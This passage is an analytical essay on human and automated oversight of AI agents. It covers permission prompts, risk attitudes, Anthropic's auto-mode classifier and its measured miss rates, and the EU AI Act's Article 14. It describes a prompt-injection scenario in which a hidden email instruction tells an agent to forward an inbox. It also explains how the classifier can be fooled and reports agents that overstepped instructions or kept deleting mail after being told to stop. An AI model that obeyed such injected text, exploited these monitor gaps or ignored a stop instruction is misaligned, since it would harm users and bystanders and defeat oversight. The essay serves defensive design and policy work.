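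When only the user is at risk, much depends on whether they understand the risk. The philosopher Joel Feinberg held that the state may prevent people from harming themselves when their conduct is substantially nonvoluntary. Someone who has never heard of prompt injection has not chosen to risk it, so delaying them long enough to explain it respects their choice. If they understand and still want to go ahead with their own files and money, the case for stopping them is weak.

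The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that a refusal often counts even when the person lacks the information needed for valid consent. For example, doctors may not force surgery on a competent adult who refuses it, even if the refusal rests on a simple misunderstanding. The same asymmetry makes sense for agents. A user need not explain why they refuse an action, but their approval deserves full weight only if they knew what they were approving.

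### Whose attitude to risk an agent should follow

A well-informed user and a well-meaning developer can still want an agent to take different risks. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024), a study by the research organisation Rethink Priorities with funding from OpenAI, gives the example of Nate and Kate, who are each planning a dinner. Both value a popular restaurant more than twice as highly as a mediocre one, and both think they have a 50% chance of getting a table at the popular one. Nate takes the chance and Kate books the mediocre restaurant because their attitudes to risk differ.

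Expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice, multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. If the mediocre restaurant is worth 10 and the popular one 22, the gamble is worth 11, so both should take it. Many real people are more like Kate. In a problem devised by the economist Maurice Allais, most people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet most also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. In both cases, choosing the riskier option means giving up an 11% chance of $1 million for a 10% chance of $5 million. No set of values for the money makes both preferences fit the theory.

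Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two ways to design an agent. A proxy agent copies its user's attitude to risk, much as a personal assistant learns a client's preferences. With an off-the-shelf tool, the developer sets the attitude to risk or keeps it within narrow limits.

Suppose an agent could clear out old mail in two ways. Deleting everything that looks unimportant would save an hour, with a 1% chance of losing a message that takes 40 hours to replace. Subtracting the expected loss of 24 minutes leaves an expected gain of 36 minutes. Deleting only obvious junk would save 30 minutes with no risk. An agent that maximised expected time saved would delete more, but a cautious user might much prefer the safe half hour.

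The developer may find the gamble more attractive than the user does. Over a million independent clean-ups, the developer would expect about 10,000 bad losses and an average gain very close to 36 minutes, whereas each user faces the gamble alone. But Clatterbuck and colleagues point out that reckless agents expose their developers to legal and reputational trouble, which could make a developer more cautious than some of its customers.

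The proxy model seems right when only the user would bear the loss, at least if the user understands the risk. It is a poor guide when Bob needs an answer to the missing message, because a user's willingness to take risks doesn't give them the right to risk other people's affairs. In that case, the developer has good reason to set a limit that the user can tighten but not loosen.

Finding out a user's attitude to risk is hard. Clatterbuck and colleagues conclude that hypothetical choices do not predict actual ones, so a questionnaire at installation may not help much. If a developer instead inferred the attitude from past approvals, someone who approved every prompt by reflex would look like someone who enjoys taking risks.

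## Designing oversight for people who approve almost everything

A permission prompt protects people only if they read it, recognise the danger and are willing to interrupt their work. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its prompts, and Anthropic's paid testers refused only 13.6% of plainly dangerous commands. Urging users to pay more attention probably won't help much, because many see little danger to themselves and are nearly always right that the next action is harmless. Companies should design oversight for a busy user who trusts the agent and has already approved dozens of prompts that day.

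### Five ways to oversee an email agent

Suppose an agent answers routine mail, and a message arrives with a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Each of these arrangements might prevent the theft:

| Arrangement | What the user has to do | How the theft could still succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Opening notice | Read it once and remember it while working | The user has forgotten it when the message arrives |
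| Approval of each action | Read and judge every prompt | The prompt looks like dozens of harmless ones |
| Approval of a plan | Judge one description of the work ahead | The agent reads the hidden instruction after the user has approved the plan |
| Automated review | Answer an occasional question | The check concludes that the user wanted the mail forwarded |
| Limits set in advance | Decide once what the agent may do | The user allowed it to write to any address |

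An opening notice requires almost no effort from the user but achieves very little. In the experiment with compromised agents, only 24% of the people who received one confirmed seeing it. It can still convey facts that don't change, such as that the agent can send mail.

Approving each action works best when prompts are rare. If an agent asks only before sending emails, and sends three a day, its user has time to read all three. If it also asks before every search and every label, the important prompts get lost among the others.

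Users scrutinize plans more closely, rejecting 39% of them. A plan to archive the newsletters, draft two replies and send nothing is easy to judge without technical knowledge. But the user approves the plan before the agent has read the mail, so the user can't tell from it what instructions the agent will find there. Software could close part of this gap by enforcing the plan. If the plan was to send nothing, the software would block the agent from sending mail until the user approved a new plan.

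Limits set in advance keep working while the user is asleep, and they do not depend on anyone recognising an attack. Siegler's rule that his agents may not write emails is one example. But useful work often needs the access that such limits remove. Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but high-maintenance, because users have to configure each new capability and anything that needs the network breaks the isolation. People who tire of this may grant too much access, as the broad rules in many Claude Code users' settings suggest.

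For the mailbox, a combination of arrangements would probably work better than any one alone. The agent could read and label mail freely, and move messages to a recoverable bin but not erase them. It could write only to people the user already corresponds with, and would ask before sending each email. The user would then see only a handful of prompts a day, all about something they are well placed to judge.

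### How automated review decides

Anthropic's automated check for Claude Code has two layers. The first scans whatever the agent reads for hidden instructions and adds a warning to the agent's context if it finds any. In the second, a separate AI model called a classifier reviews actions before they run. Routine steps, such as reading files or editing them inside the project, skip the classifier. For everything else, the classifier applies a fast filter that blocks when in doubt, then reasons more carefully about whatever the filter flagged.

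The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the material the agent has read. A compromised agent therefore can't use explanations to get an action approved, and text hidden in an email never reaches the classifier. But the classifier sometimes can't determine where a detail came from. If an agent deletes "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier can't distinguish whether the agent looked it up or invented it.

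When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software returns to manual approval.

In Anthropic's tests of an early version, the fast filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. Adding the second look cut the false alarms to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%. The 17% figure comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

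If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, about five out of six blocks at these rates would still stop a safe action. These mistaken blocks do little harm as long as the agent finds another way by itself. If each one prompted the user, users would soon learn to approve those prompts without reading them too.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but was wrong about what the user had agreed to. For example, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to a project), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. An email agent's check could make the same kind of error. A user who asks an agent to sort out the invoices may want them filed, but the check might let the agent pay them.

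### What a person adds to the check

The published counts from Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers make it possible to calculate how much human approval adds to automated review. Anthropic gave the totals and the number of commands that only one of the two stopped, and the rest follow by subtraction:

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
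| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The check alone stopped 937 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.0%. If either a refusal or a block had been enough to stop a command, together they would have stopped 137 + 800 + 6 = 943, or 89.6%. Adding the person would raise detection by about half a percentage point but require a prompt before every action.

Testers also did worse on the commands that the check missed. They refused 14.6% of the commands it blocked (137 of 937) but only 5.2% of those it allowed (6 of 116), a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance. Some commands were probably harder for both the testers and the check to recognise. A second reviewer helps most when they notice different things from the first, but the check also blocked most of the commands these testers refused.

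The same table shows a risk in having the check ask the user about risky actions instead of blocking them. If it had asked about all 937 commands, and the testers had answered as they did in the experiment, they would have approved 800. Only 137 of the 1,053 would have been stopped, slightly fewer than with ordinary prompts. People would probably read rare questions more carefully than frequent ones, but the testers refused only about 17% even early in a session. For the worst actions, an outright block is safer. Anthropic's check is designed never to approve sending secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

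The calculation leaves out false alarms, because every command in it was dangerous. The separate figure of 0.4% suggests that Anthropic's check rarely blocks harmless commands, but it comes from the company's staff, whose work may differ from other people's.

The testing also gives little evidence about unfamiliar failures, because the testers saw dangers that Anthropic had thought of and an attacker looks for others. When Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the check with synthetic examples, Anthropic used some of the results to strengthen it, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. A company can improve a check for all its users at once, but it cannot improve their attention that way. However, an attacker who finds a way past the check can use it against all of them, while careless users make different mistakes.

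Finally, the testers had no special knowledge of the project. In one incident at Anthropic, a user told an agent to "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the computing job with the most similar name. An automated check can only detect that the match is uncertain, but the job's owner may see at a glance that it is the wrong one. If people working on their own projects refused half of the 116 commands that the check missed, the combined rate would rise to about 94.5%. This experiment found that human review adds little when reviewers are inattentive and have little at stake.

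### From an option to the default

Anthropic first offered auto mode as an option earlier in 2026. At the time, Claude Code required approval before every file change and shell command, a default that Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* called "purposefully conservative". The company recommended using the new mode in isolated environments.

On 7 August, Anthropic announced that new sessions on individual and small-team plans would start in auto mode. Hall (2026), in *PSA*, reported that the change took effect on 14 August. People who had set their own default kept it, and some others were asked once whether they wanted to switch. Large organisations and customers using the model through cloud services still had to opt in, though Anthropic planned to change their default too. On 22 October, it announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps the following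 week.

The October change extends automated review well beyond the setting Anthropic had published evidence about. Anthropic notes that the data in its announcement come only from Claude Code. A command that deletes a database often has a recognisable form, but an email that offends a customer may look like any other email. The check might work just as well on email, but the experiment on coding commands did not test that.

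Vonk (2026), a developer, writes in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* that he had already switched to auto mode in June. He knew what it did and accepted that any trouble would be his fault. He sees the new default differently because it also applies to people who never thought about it. For them, Anthropic now decides which actions count as dangerous, builds the model that judges those actions and chooses how many errors to tolerate. The company also gains when agents work longer without interruption, and it reports that teams and businesses using auto mode complete about 25% more proposed code changes.

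Anthropic replies that most users weren't exercising the judgment they are said to be losing. On safety, this is convincing for users who resemble its testers but less so for careful users, and Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action closely. Users can return to manual approval with a keyboard shortcut, but this helps only those who know the default has changed and understand why it might matter.

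The reply also treats all approvals alike. People who approve shell commands with little scrutiny may have firm views about what is sent in their name, and the surveys found that many people want to keep the final say over messages and payments. A default could leave technical steps to the automated check but still ask the user before an agent sends an email or spends money.

When a company takes over the decision to approve actions from its users, it should also take on some of the responsibility. If a user approved an action, the company can say the user agreed to it. That defence is much weaker if the user never saw the action and the company's own check allowed it. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, observe that American software companies have sometimes shifted the job of managing risk onto end-users, which works badly when users have little practical control.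 A company that reviews actions on its users' behalf could reasonably keep a record of what the check allowed, publish its error rates for email as well as code, and compensate people for losses it should have prevented.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, but it does not require a person to approve each action. According to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the oversight measures should match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The people responsible for oversight must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The supplier must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces.

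*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) argues that sending every action to a human reviewer would satisfy the letter of Article 14 but defeat its purpose, and the testers' 13.6% figure supports that view. Automated review could comply if people can still follow the agent's work and intervene in time.

It is hard to intervene in time when an agent is acting. Gardhouse and colleagues object that Article 14 assumes people can understand an agent's behaviour as it happens and can halt or reverse it. A stop button would have helped Summer Yue, whose agent kept deleting messages after she told it to stop, but it cannot recall an email that has already been sent. For irreversible actions, oversight has to come beforehand, as a limit on what the agent can do or a prompt for approval.

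The AI Act is right to require suppliers to enable awareness of automation bias, but awareness is a weak remedy. Many developers who knew about security incidents still approved actions without looking closely, and a supplier might try to meet the requirement with just an opening notice. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law focuses on suppliers and neglects how design and context cause over-reliance, and that the duty to enable awareness is hard to enforce. Regulators could instead ask suppliers for a measured result, such as how many simulated dangerous actions their users stop.

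Organisations that use high-risk systems have lighter duties. They must assign competent people to oversight, monitor the system and suspend it if serious risks appear. But Gardhouse and colleagues find no clear duty to implement the oversight measures the supplier recommends. An employer could buy an agent with excellent controls and then reward staff for clearing prompts quickly.

None of these duties applies yet. Article 14 was due to take effect in August 2026, but an amending law postponed it. That law entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, attributes the delay partly to unfinished technical standards.

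Whether Article 14 will cover a general-purpose agent depends on what the agent is for. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that agents fall under the Act's general definition of an AI system, but the high-risk rules apply only to agents that count as high-risk. The Commission's *AI Act* overview does not include sorting email among its examples of high-risk uses. But according to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), an employer that uses an ordinary email agent to rank job applicants can become legally responsible as its supplier.

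The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would go further, treating a system as high-risk if the company presents it as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising encouraged them. The makers of two equally capable email agents could therefore have different legal duties if one advertised its agent only for sorting newsletters and the other said its agent could handle everything, including hiring. The guidelines are a draft and will not be binding, so a court could disagree.

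A company also cannot escape the high-risk rules by adding a permission prompt, because under the draft, according to the law firm Arthur Cox, human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk. This removes an incentive to add prompts merely for legal protection. The Act places no duty of oversight on people who use agents for purely personal purposes, because its definition of a deployer, on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* page, excludes them, so they depend on whatever the supplier provides.

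### Who should set the defaults

Security researchers would generally give agents less access than enthusiastic users want. A software company has to take a side, because its software needs a default setting and many people will never change it. Employers also choose defaults. The health company Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees.

Security researchers can measure how often a check makes each kind of error, but which errors to accept is a value judgment. When Anthropic added a second look to its check, the check raised about 810 fewer false alarms per 10,000 harmless actions but missed roughly one more in every ten dangerous actions.

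Users should be able to change defaults that protect only themselves, though these should start out cautious where a loss would be irreversible. Defaults that protect other people, such as Bob with his medical letter, need a minimum standard that users cannot switch off.

Bystanders are also the best reason for involving the public in setting that minimum. A company hears from customers who complain about interruptions and can count how many leave. Bob is not a customer and may never learn that an agent exposed his letter. Elected governments represent him in principle, but they leave much of the detail to technical standards. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the members of the European committee writing the AI Act's standards come largely from industry, and that few people from universities and civil society take part, often because they lack resources or don't know they can.

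Opening the process to more people does not guarantee them influence. Independent experts chaired the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, and more than a thousand participants contributed over nine months. But the law still gave the companies that build the models a leading role, and critics complained that several American companies had privileged access near the end.

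A better process might bring together a few dozen people chosen by lot, including users, non-users and people who correspond with agent users, and pay them. Security researchers would explain the measured risks. The panel would then recommend which kinds of action need a prompt, which the software should block and how many errors of each kind are acceptable. A regulator could turn the recommendations into minimum standards and review them every year, leaving companies free to be stricter.

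A public panel could fail in the same way as a questionnaire. If asked about one action at a time, its members might demand approval for nearly everything and so recreate the prompts that nobody reads. The panel should therefore have a fixed number of prompts to allocate, say ten a day, and learn how much less reliably people detect problems as prompts increase. Members who wanted a prompt before every deletion would then have to give up prompts for other actions.

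Companies may object that such a panel would be too slow for products that change every month. The panel should therefore stay out of technical details and focus on the choice between interrupting a user and exposing a bystander, which changes more slowly than the software. A panel that included people in Bob's position might decide that email agents should leave medical messages alone unless the user asks otherwise. Customers who mainly want fewer interruptions would be less likely to propose that default.
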